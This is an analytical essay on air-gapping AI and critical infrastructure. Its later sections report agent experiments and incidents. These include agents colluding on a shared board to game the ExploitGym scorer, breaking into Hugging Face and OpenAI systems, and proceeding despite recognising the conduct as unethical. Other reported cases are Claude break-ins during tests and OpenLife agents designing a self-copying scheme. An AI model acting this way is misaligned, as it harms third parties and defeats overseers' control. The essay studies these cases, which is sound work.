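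Operators watch the control loop on screens in a control room, where they can change the target, answer alarms or take over by hand. The screens display what the sensors and controllers report, so if someone tampers with those reports, the operators may see normal readings while the water becomes unsafe.

A separate safety system acts without waiting for the operators or the controller. In this plant it has its own sensor and shuts off the chlorine if the level in the water goes above 4 milligrams per litre. Engineers can also choose equipment that is too weak to do much harm. A pump that delivers at most 1,600 grams of chlorine an hour can't add more than 4 milligrams per litre when the water is at full flow. But if the flow drops to 100,000 litres an hour at night, the same pump can add 16 milligrams per litre.

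Too little chlorine is a harder problem, because shutting off the chlorine pump would make it worse. The safety system has to close the plant's outlet instead, and the town then draws its water from the reservoir. If the reservoir holds 12 hours' supply, the staff have 12 hours to fix the fault. Many machines have a safe position to fall back to, but stopping a water plant for too long is itself an emergency.

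### Three ways to use AI in the plant

AI could improve on the simple loop by combining rain gauge readings with measurements of the river's cloudiness and raising the dose before the dirty water arrives. The danger depends largely on how its output reaches the pump.

| Arrangement | How a bad answer reaches the water | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AI sets the dose | Directly, until a person or the safety system steps in | Human judgement before each change |
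| AI advises an operator | The operator accepts it | Instant reactions, and some of the operator's time |
| AI receives readings over a one-way link | Someone outside the plant acts on it or passes it on | All automatic use of the AI's answers inside the plant |

An AI that sets the chlorine dose reacts quickly at any hour. Engineers would normally limit the doses it can choose, but good limits are hard to find. Suppose it may choose any dose between 1.5 and 3 milligrams per litre. On an ordinary day, this leaves between 0.3 and 1.8 milligrams per litre in the water, which may be wrong but isn't a disaster. After the storm, a dose of 1.5 leaves nothing, because the dirt can use up 1.8. The engineers could base the limits on the measured chlorine instead, but that measurement is half an hour late.

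The AI could also do harm too small to trigger the safety system. If the outlet closes when chlorine falls to 0.2 milligrams and the AI keeps it at 0.3 for weeks, the outlet stays open, but homes at the far end of the pipes may get water with no chlorine left. Running the AI on an isolated computer inside the plant would make it harder for outsiders to tamper with, but wouldn't correct this mistake.

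If the AI only advises, an operator can reject a suggestion that makes no sense, such as cutting the chlorine in a storm. But the operator needs time to judge each one. If the AI made a suggestion every five minutes, reviewing each for two minutes would take more than three hours of an eight-hour shift. Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT* warns that operators who receive too many alerts may begin approving them automatically. The plant could reduce the load by limiting the AI to suggestions that would change the dose by more than 0.3 milligrams. Most of these would come when the weather changed.

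With a one-way link out of the plant, the AI can't change the dose, falsify the screens or silence an alarm. It can still detect that a pump is drawing more power than usual and will probably fail next month. Someone in the office then orders a part, and the plant loses nothing by having a person in between. In a storm there is less time, so the office would have to telephone the AI's advice to the control room. If the operators got used to doing whatever the office told them, the AI would in effect be setting the dose despite the one-way link.

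The one-way link therefore loses little of AI's benefit for maintenance but much of its benefit for fast control. Fast control is more useful where the existing control loop performs badly. A water plant on a muddy river might avoid many hours of poor dosing, while one that draws from a deep, clean lake may hardly need fast control.

### What CISA and its partners advise

On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security bodies from the United States and six allied countries published voluntary advice on these choices, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies don't tell utilities to keep AI out. They note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models that spot odd readings or balance loads. Other predictive models forecast when equipment will need repair.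 Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are typically used in the business offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

The agencies' strongest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false answers. So a chatbot shouldn't replace the system that shuts off the chlorine. It is less clear whether one could set the everyday dose, since a bad dose can also hurt people. The agencies also advise utilities to limit how much any AI actively controls without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

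The agencies prefer arrangements in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no standing access to the plant's network. Where data has to travel to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. This is weaker than requiring a data diode, because if ordinary software sends the data, someone who takes over the computer at the edge of the plant may be able to send commands back. The agencies also warn that an attacker could use a central store of operating data to plan a more precise attack, and that a model trained on such data may retain some of it.

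Much of the rest of the agencies' advice is about AI that simply makes mistakes. A model may become less accurate when conditions change, such as when a plant starts drawing from a new river. The agencies want utilities to decide in advance how bad the model's output must get before the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Manual control works only if somebody still knows how to run the plant, and staff who rely on AI may forget. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and even their own senses.

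They also advise comparing how often an AI raises false alarms with how often real emergencies occur. If an AI checks the chlorine in a water supply every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, it will raise about 1,050 false alarms a year. If there are two real emergencies a year and the AI catches both, only about one alarm in 500 is real. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right about nearly all of them but would miss both emergencies.

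A utility can also lose its air gap by buying a new machine. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether the product can run offline, and to make sure they can control which AI features are switched on.

To illustrate the possible benefits, the agencies describe a fictional company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. These targets are not evidence of what AI achieves in practice. An AI that could only read the generator's data could meet them, so a plant could seek such benefits without letting AI control anything.

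### What the United States and China have said about weapons

For weapons, governments have talked mostly about keeping a person in charge of the decision. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they agreed that people, not AI, must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point.

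Their written statements since then have been less specific about weapons. After Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but nothing about human control of weapons.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a general might have to approve an offensive, but AI could then choose the individual targets.

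China's written account of the same meeting is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times, but he doesn't mention weapons in that passage. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but didn't mention AI. Unlike the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, which is in writing, the broader promise about military decisions rests on Bessent's spoken account.

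None of these statements requires a physical air gap. A missile crew could keep human control over a launch and still rely on AI to tell them whether an attack was under way. The chlorine adviser poses the same problem, but here people have much less time and the consequences are far worse. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI's report of incoming missiles may have no independent way to check it. Keeping a human in charge protects people from a bad recommendation only if that human has other evidence and a real chance to reject it.

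Physical separation would protect against a different risk, that an AI could reach the launch equipment without asking anyone. A country could both require a human decision to launch and wire the equipment so that no computer can fire it alone. Proving this to a rival would be difficult, because foreign inspectors who examined the wiring would learn secrets about the weapons.

### Sloan's case for unplugging

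In *The Galactica option*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) argues for disconnecting civilian equipment from the internet. The title refers to *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series in which an old warship survives an attack by machines partly because its computers aren't networked. Writing on 8 April, Sloan argues that people now share the internet with tireless artificial hackers, and that most things never needed to be online, including electricity substations, home refrigerators and his own car. He thinks many of them went online during a fashion for "smart" devices, simply because it was possible.

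Sloan accepts that connections have benefits, but thinks the danger clearly outweighs them in many cases. He admits that an air gap isn't foolproof, since someone carried the Stuxnet worm into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant on a USB stick. Even so, he estimates that a good air gap makes a system about 1,000 times more secure. He gives no calculation, so the figure is best read as "much more secure".

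A utility would usually ask whether a connected substation is secure enough, but Sloan would have it justify connecting the substation at all. His argument is nearly decisive for a refrigerator, which keeps milk cold just as well offline. It is harder to apply to a substation, because the power company may use the connection every day to see which lines are overloaded and switch them remotely.

### Arming the defenders instead

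The more than 100 organisations that signed the open letter OpenAI published on 27 August 2026 would rather make connected systems safer. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, several large banks and many security firms. The signatories want governments to give water utilities, hospitals and local authorities access to capable defensive AI, along with authorised testing and practical help. They also ask AI companies to contribute substantial funding and training. Axios noted that the signatories didn't commit to any deadlines or specific investments.

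Chris Meserole leads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of six large AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony given to the US Congress in June, Meserole (2026) described how AI can help defend computer systems. An agent can test a system's defences by attacking it, find a flaw before a criminal does, then write and test a fix. It can also sort through more security alerts than a person could read. Meserole thought that small operators in sectors such as water and energy were especially exposed. Skilled attackers might once have considered them not worth the effort, but automation greatly reduces that effort.

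John Gallagher, a vice president at the industrial security company Viakoo, doubts that defenders can move fast enough. He told SiliconANGLE that repair in critical infrastructure is "glacial". A plant has to negotiate a time to shut down, and a machine that doesn't restart can be very expensive. He also compared an AI company that releases stronger models while warning of disaster to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". Viakoo sells security too, so he isn't neutral, but his point about repair doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

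Slow repairs are more dangerous when attackers move quickly. The security firm CrowdStrike found that in the first half of 2026, attackers started using 88% of newly published demonstrations of how to exploit a flaw within 48 hours. If a plant installs fixes only during a shutdown every three months, a flaw found at a random time remains unfixed for about 45 days on average. The plant would be exposed for about 43 of those days, even if AI had written a perfect fix on the first day.

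### Where the two proposals conflict

Sloan and the letter's signatories disagree less than they appear to. The signatories recommend "compensating controls" for systems that nobody can repair without disrupting essential services. These controls make a flaw less dangerous without fixing it, and disconnecting the system is an obvious example. Sloan describes disconnection as one option within a project to strengthen cyber defence. His proposal would still let a technician bring a laptop with an AI model to a disconnected substation and search the controllers for flaws.

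People who disagree about air-gapping could still agree on monitoring. A one-way link can send a plant's readings to an AI, which can watch for attacks and call or message an engineer if it detects one.

Isolating a plant conflicts with using AI to defend it when defenders want an outside AI to act inside the plant. An AI that can block an intruder within a second, or install a fix overnight at 60 substations, needs a connection to the equipment there. An attacker who takes over that AI, or the company that runs it, can use the same connection. Diana Kelley of the AI security company Noma Security told SiliconANGLE that attackers can now target a company's own agents. A utility therefore has to decide whether the defensive AI would stop more attacks than its connection would let in.

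For office computers the answer is probably yes, because staff need the internet anyway and can install fixes quickly. For a controller that has opened the same valve for 15 years, Sloan's argument is stronger. The controller rarely needs new software, and its owner can seldom stop it for repairs. Even the best defensive AI can't shorten the wait for the next shutdown.

### What disconnection costs

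The biggest drawback of an air gap may be the loss of remote operation. Suppose a storm trips the breakers at 12 of a power company's 60 substations, each serving 10,000 customers. An operator with remote control can close one breaker a minute and restore everyone in 12 minutes. Without remote control, three crews have to drive to the substations. If each visit takes 40 minutes, the last customers get power back after two hours and 40 minutes, and the average customer waits about an hour and a half longer than with remote control.

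Two such storms a year would add about 374,000 customer-hours without power. If hackers shut down all 60 substations for two days, customers would lose 28.8 million customer-hours. On these figures, disconnection would not increase expected outage time if it lowered the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 1.3 percentage points. A company that put the chance at one in 1,000 would stay connected, while one that put it at one in 20 would disconnect if it trusted the air gap. The company could avoid the driving by staffing every substation day and night, but that would take about 250 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

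A private network would avoid most of this cost. The company could run its own cables from the control room to the substations, with no link to the internet or to its offices. Operators could close breakers remotely, and an AI system on the internet would have no direct route to them. This would address Sloan's complaint about things being online. But a private network isn't as safe as 60 separate substations, because anyone who gets into the control room can reach all of them at once.

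Repairs would also take longer. A manufacturer's engineer who can log in from another country may find a fault in an hour, but might need two days to arrive in person. Staff would have to carry every software update to the site. But an isolated controller can go longer without a security update, since most attackers can't reach the flaw.

Small utilities face the most awkward choice. A town with one water plant and no security staff would gain a lot by disconnecting the plant from outside networks, and could do so this week, while a programme to supply it with defensive AI might take years to arrive. But the town may depend on a contractor who looks after a dozen plants remotely. It could keep that help by sending readings out over a one-way link and having the contractor phone an operator when something needs changing, provided it can afford to keep an operator on site.

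## What AI agents have done when given latitude

How much people should give up to isolate AI depends partly on what AI agents do when they have room to decide. Evidence about the goals they choose is different from evidence about how they pursue goals that people have given them. If an agent steals to complete an assigned task, people learn something about its methods. To learn what goals it would choose, they would have to give it resources and time without assigning it a task.

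In the best-known incidents involving AI agents, people set the task and the agents pursued it recklessly. A few smaller and much less dramatic experiments came closer to letting agents choose what to do.

### Agents with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Szeider ran each model three times, for a total of 18 runs of ten cycles each. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a private note to itself for the next one. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually just answered. It couldn't run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

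In seven of the runs, the model set itself a project. One run of OpenAI's o3 developed a new search algorithm based on how ants find their way and wrote a program to test it. Since it couldn't run the program, it went through the code step by step and found four bugs. In another four runs, the model experimented on itself. For example, a Gemini model wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of o3 and GPT-5 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

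Nobody had asked for any of this, but the consequences were minor. No model asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but 18 runs are too few to show that such behavior is rare. If 15% of such runs led to a request for more capabilities, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 18 runs. The models also had no money to spend and nothing to take.

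The consistency of each model is less impressive than it looks, because Szeider set the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs more alike. The prompt also described the model as designed for "continuous exploration", so a model that explored was partly following instructions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) argues that programs and prompts always constrain the goals such agents set themselves, so the agents only appear to choose freely. People's upbringing constrains them too, but experimenters can easily rewrite a prompt and get different choices, which they can't do with an upbringing.

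AI models may make similar choices when they can only write. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 models each wrote 20 essays on topics of their choice. Another model sorted the essays and labelled 336 of the 400 "contemplative". The models seldom wrote anything informative or instructive, although that is mostly what people use them for. When they had tools, different models chose different tasks, and the more capable ones did more and covered more topics in a session. If that pattern continues, a very capable system could be expensive to run when it chooses its own tasks.

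### Idle in the office

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four imaginary workplaces out of files: a city dividing up a public budget, a hospital planning its ward staff, a college putting together its course catalogue and a town monitoring its waterways. Each contained problems that an agent could find and deal with, such as a review waiting for a decision. The researchers ran ten models through these workplaces 1,800 times, with open instructions such as "Do what you want" and up to 50 steps per run.

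The agents opened the records in 97% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. In 80% they wrote nothing and kept going until they reached the limit. They spent much of the time rereading files. Asking them to "have a look at the files and see what needs doing" made little difference. When told to write a summary of the files, they produced something 86% of the time, but in half of those runs they never opened the records.

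This waste is hardly what worries people about AGI. The agents rarely tested the limits of their environment, and in most of the cases where they did, they only reasoned about software they couldn't load. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so the experiment's design explains some of the idleness.

Most of the ten models were also small or old. Kozachek and Srivastava added a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the "see what needs doing" runs. It worked on at least one of the planted problems in 87% of those runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. Such a file might be worse for a hospital than an idle agent, since somebody has to notice the mistake before the wards are short of nurses.

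### Agents with an allowance

The experiment closest to a free AGI began in spring 2026. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents memory, internet access and money, but no task, and reported on about twelve weeks of their activity. Running an agent used up its budget, and the agent would stop if the budget ran out. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents could support themselves.

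The agents couldn't pay their own running costs. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another made animations out of text characters. A third, which had named itself sami, wrote essays and built a small game, partly because a stranger on a forum had asked for one. On day 85 somebody bought sami's book of essays for $5, a third of the $15 daily allowance the researchers were by then paying to keep the agents running.

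The agents made a thousand pieces of music that nobody had asked for, a small and harmless version of the kind of project that critics of free AGI fear. There is little sign that many people wanted what the agents made. When the agents posted in bulk, hardly anyone responded, and one person dismissed the posts as "slop". The agents then wrote less and looked for places where readers might be interested. So they could notice that a method was failing, though this is easier than noticing that a project isn't worth doing.

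Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt to seize resources or escape containment. The agents did design a scheme for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another computer if the group agreed that the agent's own computer had died. The researchers had encouraged this kind of behavior, which resembles the drive for self-preservation that Omohundro predicted. They deleted an instruction in the original software that told agents not to pursue self-preservation or resources, and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents began doing more on their own initiative soon afterwards, but the researchers say they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new wording from behavior that emerged by itself. People also opened accounts for the agents and repaired their failures.

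The AI Village, a long-running public project, gives each of several agents a computer, internet access and a shared group chat. AI Digest, which runs the project, usually sets the agents a goal but sometimes lets them choose their own. In one such period, the agents took personality tests, made artwork and wrote a framework for AI ethics. In another such period, in December 2025, they spent two and a half days getting a single file from one agent to another. AI Digest also noted that the agents tended to over-systematise, producing, for example, an 11,000-word protocol for managing their memories.

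Earlier that year, o3 had looked into hiring a venue for $460 to $920 and proposed charging it to a shared credit card. A human pointed out that there was no such card. The mistake cost little because o3 had no money to spend and a human was there to correct it. A fully free AGI would have money and could ignore the correction.

According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the models of spring 2025 abandoned their goals and made spreadsheets instead, while those of the following winter stayed on task and persisted through setbacks. Persistence makes an agent more useful if its goal is good, but it also lets an agent with a poor goal do more damage.

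Agents have behaved much worse in simulated societies. Emergence AI, an American company, ran five simulated worlds with ten agents each for just over two weeks. Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026) reports that this happened in some of the worlds. The thefts were only simulated, and agents trained on a great many stories may have treated the world as fiction. Szeider's models had no other agents to steal from. What agents do with their freedom therefore seems to depend heavily on the environment the experimenter gives them, and neither result is a reliable guide to what an AGI would do with a data centre.

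### The shop that sold metal cubes

A shop manager works toward a goal set by someone else but makes most of the decisions. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model had to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and chatted with customers. Anthropic published the results as *Project Vend* (2025).

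Claude lost money running a shop, which started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claude said it would stop, but it was giving discounts again within days.

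Claude spent money on the cubes for a poor reason, but it showed no sign of wanting them for their own sake. Anthropic suspected that training it to be a helpful assistant had made it too ready to say yes. An AGI with the same weakness might waste resources on whatever people suggested to it.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It also added a second AI agent as chief executive, which was less successful. The chief executive reduced discounts, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The agents also favored a contract to buy onions at a price fixed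 in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

The shop improved partly because people kept changing how it worked. That is encouraging for supervised AI, but less so for a fully free AGI, which could refuse such changes.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The largest incident so far began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

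On 7 and 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on the test. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave one another messages on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

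The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority, 6% if there were 20,000 in all. But of the 533 active on the board during the attack, over 90% soon joined in the attack. Most of them had probably tried to cheat before reaching the board, since 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 tasks that no model had solved.

The agents divided the work. One took over the notes of the agent that had founded the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited volunteers, claimed responsibility for shared equipment or vetoed one another's plans. They often got in one another's way, and some complained about it.

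According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of one computer cluster before the company detected them on 19 July. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

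### Days of effort for no extra marks

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would examine the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its code the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this, so the agents could have handed in the codes and received full marks without attacking anyone.

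The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that didn't exist. They broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI said they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons recorded by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
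|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore in case something turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The project used a lot of resources for a very poor reason. The agents were pursuing the test score, which was only a proxy for the real goal, and they misunderstood how the scoring worked. Many were also exploring without a clear idea of what they would find, and few went back to check whether the scorer was as strict as they thought. A quick test was hard to arrange, however, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

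The third row of the table is relevant to the claim that AI systems will pursue resources. Two thirds of these agents sought access that might be useful, often for the group rather than for their own tasks. But they weren't a typical sample, because most had impossible tasks, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had already found that agents break rules more often when they can't complete a task by permitted means.

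Some agents even gave up their own chances of success to help the others. In some experiments, an agent whose attempt failed would almost certainly fail its own task too, so the organisers looked for volunteers with little of their computing budget left. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, but agreed after others urged it on. OpenAI lists the agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals as one cause of the incident. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

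This makes it harder to separate ends from means. An agent that starts out trying to pass a test and ends up serving a group has, in a sense, changed its goal. But the group was still trying to pass the same test, which OpenAI had set. None of the agents is known to have used its new access for a project unrelated to the test, such as the ant research o3 chose when it had nothing else to do.

Many of the agents recorded that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and nearly all of those went ahead. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. An agent can therefore recognise that people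 would object to what it is doing and carry on regardless, as the argument against free AGI predicts.

### How much the investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six of these closely matched questions the investigators had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators couldn't run the research model that had led the attack. Their remit didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

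The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. Nobody could read that much in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators warn that the model made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and might have misled them on purpose.

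The number of messages is more certain than the motives, because it comes from files that OpenAI recovered from the board. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that they had the records of the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. They didn't check the table's figures in any detail. OpenAI agrees that the agents were mistaken about the scorer, but its account draws partly on the investigators' work, so the two aren't fully independent.

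### Other break-ins

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The false instruction partly excuses the models, though less so if they noticed signs that the systems were real.

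In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the breach "completely unacceptable" and described its direct effects as minor.

People chose the tasks in Anthropic's incidents, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents are evidence about how agents pursue goals rather than which goals they would choose. They are good evidence that capable agents can do serious damage while pursuing a goal that seemed harmless to whoever set it.

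### Whether training and lax security explain it

A sceptic can accept everything above and still think it is weak evidence about AGI. On this view, the agents did what their training had rewarded, in an environment that let them. LeCun takes a version of this view when he describes the incidents as engineering failures.

OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating and probing of this kind increased during training that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams, which probably made them more likely to cooperate when they weren't supposed to.

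Security was poor too. The agents had been leaving one another messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that nobody needed to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. OpenAI hadn't applied its usual safeguards to the test because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario", produced by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

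The hundredfold drop is the sceptics' best evidence. If changing the instructions and software reduces the behaviour that much, it can't be an unavoidable result of intelligence. But OpenAI measured the drop itself, after the event and on one kind of test.

Explaining where a habit of cheating came from doesn't make it less real, and an agent can carry the habit into new settings. Even on the sceptics' account, a leading company rewarded cheating without meaning to, and didn't understand the result until its agents had broken into another company. If training can instil bad methods by accident, it could presumably instil bad goals too, and a free AGI would then choose its projects by standards that nobody had intended to give it.

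*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. The criticism may be right, but even a prosaic problem can be hard to fix. OpenAI says that it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

The sceptics' account also supports the case for useful AI that isn't free, because better training may be able to remove behaviour that earlier training taught. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and then stopping or asking for help, which is close to the rule in Microsoft's draft code. An agent that had learned this might have correctly reported in July that its task was impossible.

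### What evidence would settle the question

Nobody has yet tested the claim about ends on the most capable models with substantial resources. A good test would give agents money, as OpenLife did, but no task. Researchers could give each agent $10,000 and three months, and let it spend, save or return the money, or ask people what they would like. They would need to try several wordings of the prompt, including some that don't describe the agent as an explorer or a form of life.

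People waste money too, so the researchers should give the same sum to some human volunteers. A panel could then judge what each project cost and whom it helped, without knowing whether a person or an AI ran it. If the agents' projects did as well as the volunteers', it would be hard to argue that systems like these choose projects badly.

The researchers could also make some projects pointless halfway through. An agent compiling a catalogue of local birds might learn that the county had just published a better one. If it stopped or found something useful to add, that would be evidence against the idea that capable systems cling to bad projects, whereas carrying on unchanged after understanding the news would be evidence for it. Other agents could be given the chance to take money from a neighbour's budget, to test whether they would deprive others to get more resources.

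Showing that a behaviour is rare would require many runs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a hundred ends in an attempt to take a neighbour's money, researchers would need about 300 independent runs with no such attempt. At $10,000 each, the runs would cost about $3 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

The claim about means is easier to test. Outside researchers could give agents a mix of possible and impossible tasks, with and without an approved way to give up, and count how many break the rules. They could check OpenAI's hundredfold figure the same way, preferably on tasks its models weren't trained on.

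Neither test could cover an AGI that people cannot overrule, because the researchers must be able to stop the experiment. An agent that knows it can be stopped has a reason to behave well that a fully free AGI would lack.

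## How useful an isolated system can be

Developers who can't tell what an AGI would do with its freedom could keep it on a disconnected computer until they know more. An isolated AGI can help only through output that people release and use, so its usefulness depends on what they release and how well they can judge it.

### Oracles that gain nothing by lying

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Oxford researchers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom concluded that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. People act on the answers they get, so an oracle could do harm through its answers alone.

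Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, looked for ways to get useful answers from an oracle while assuming the worst about it. Their oracle is as intelligent as anyone likes and wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead somebody to release it. One of their two designs, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

1. Someone asks a question that events will settle, such as how much profit a company will make next year.
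2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read what it wrote.
3. Usually people do read it, but only after the oracle has been shut down with no reward.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic grader waits for the real profit and rewards the oracle for coming close.

The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o). Here F is the true profit, o is the oracle's forecast, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people see it. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an honest forecast. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating a reader. Bengio's Scientist AI uses a similar idea when it answers questions about situations in which nobody sees its forecast.

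Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network and 26 imaginary companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, each company earned a fixed profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast, because investors and customers reacted. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For example, it would forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 if the forecast were hidden, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would have come true is 10.5, and an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have been rewarded for giving it. The counterfactual oracle is therefore less accurate about what will actually happen, but it isn't rewarded for pushing profits up or down.

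The design also limits what people can ask. If they want to know whether a treatment works, they have to test it even when the oracle's answer is hidden, because otherwise the grader has nothing to compare the answer with. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the oracle can learn from only one question in a hundred. The grader also needs information from outside, which a one-way link into the building could supply. But a request to design a better pump wouldn't work unless the grader could get the pump built and tested without anyone seeing the design.

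### How much an answer can carry

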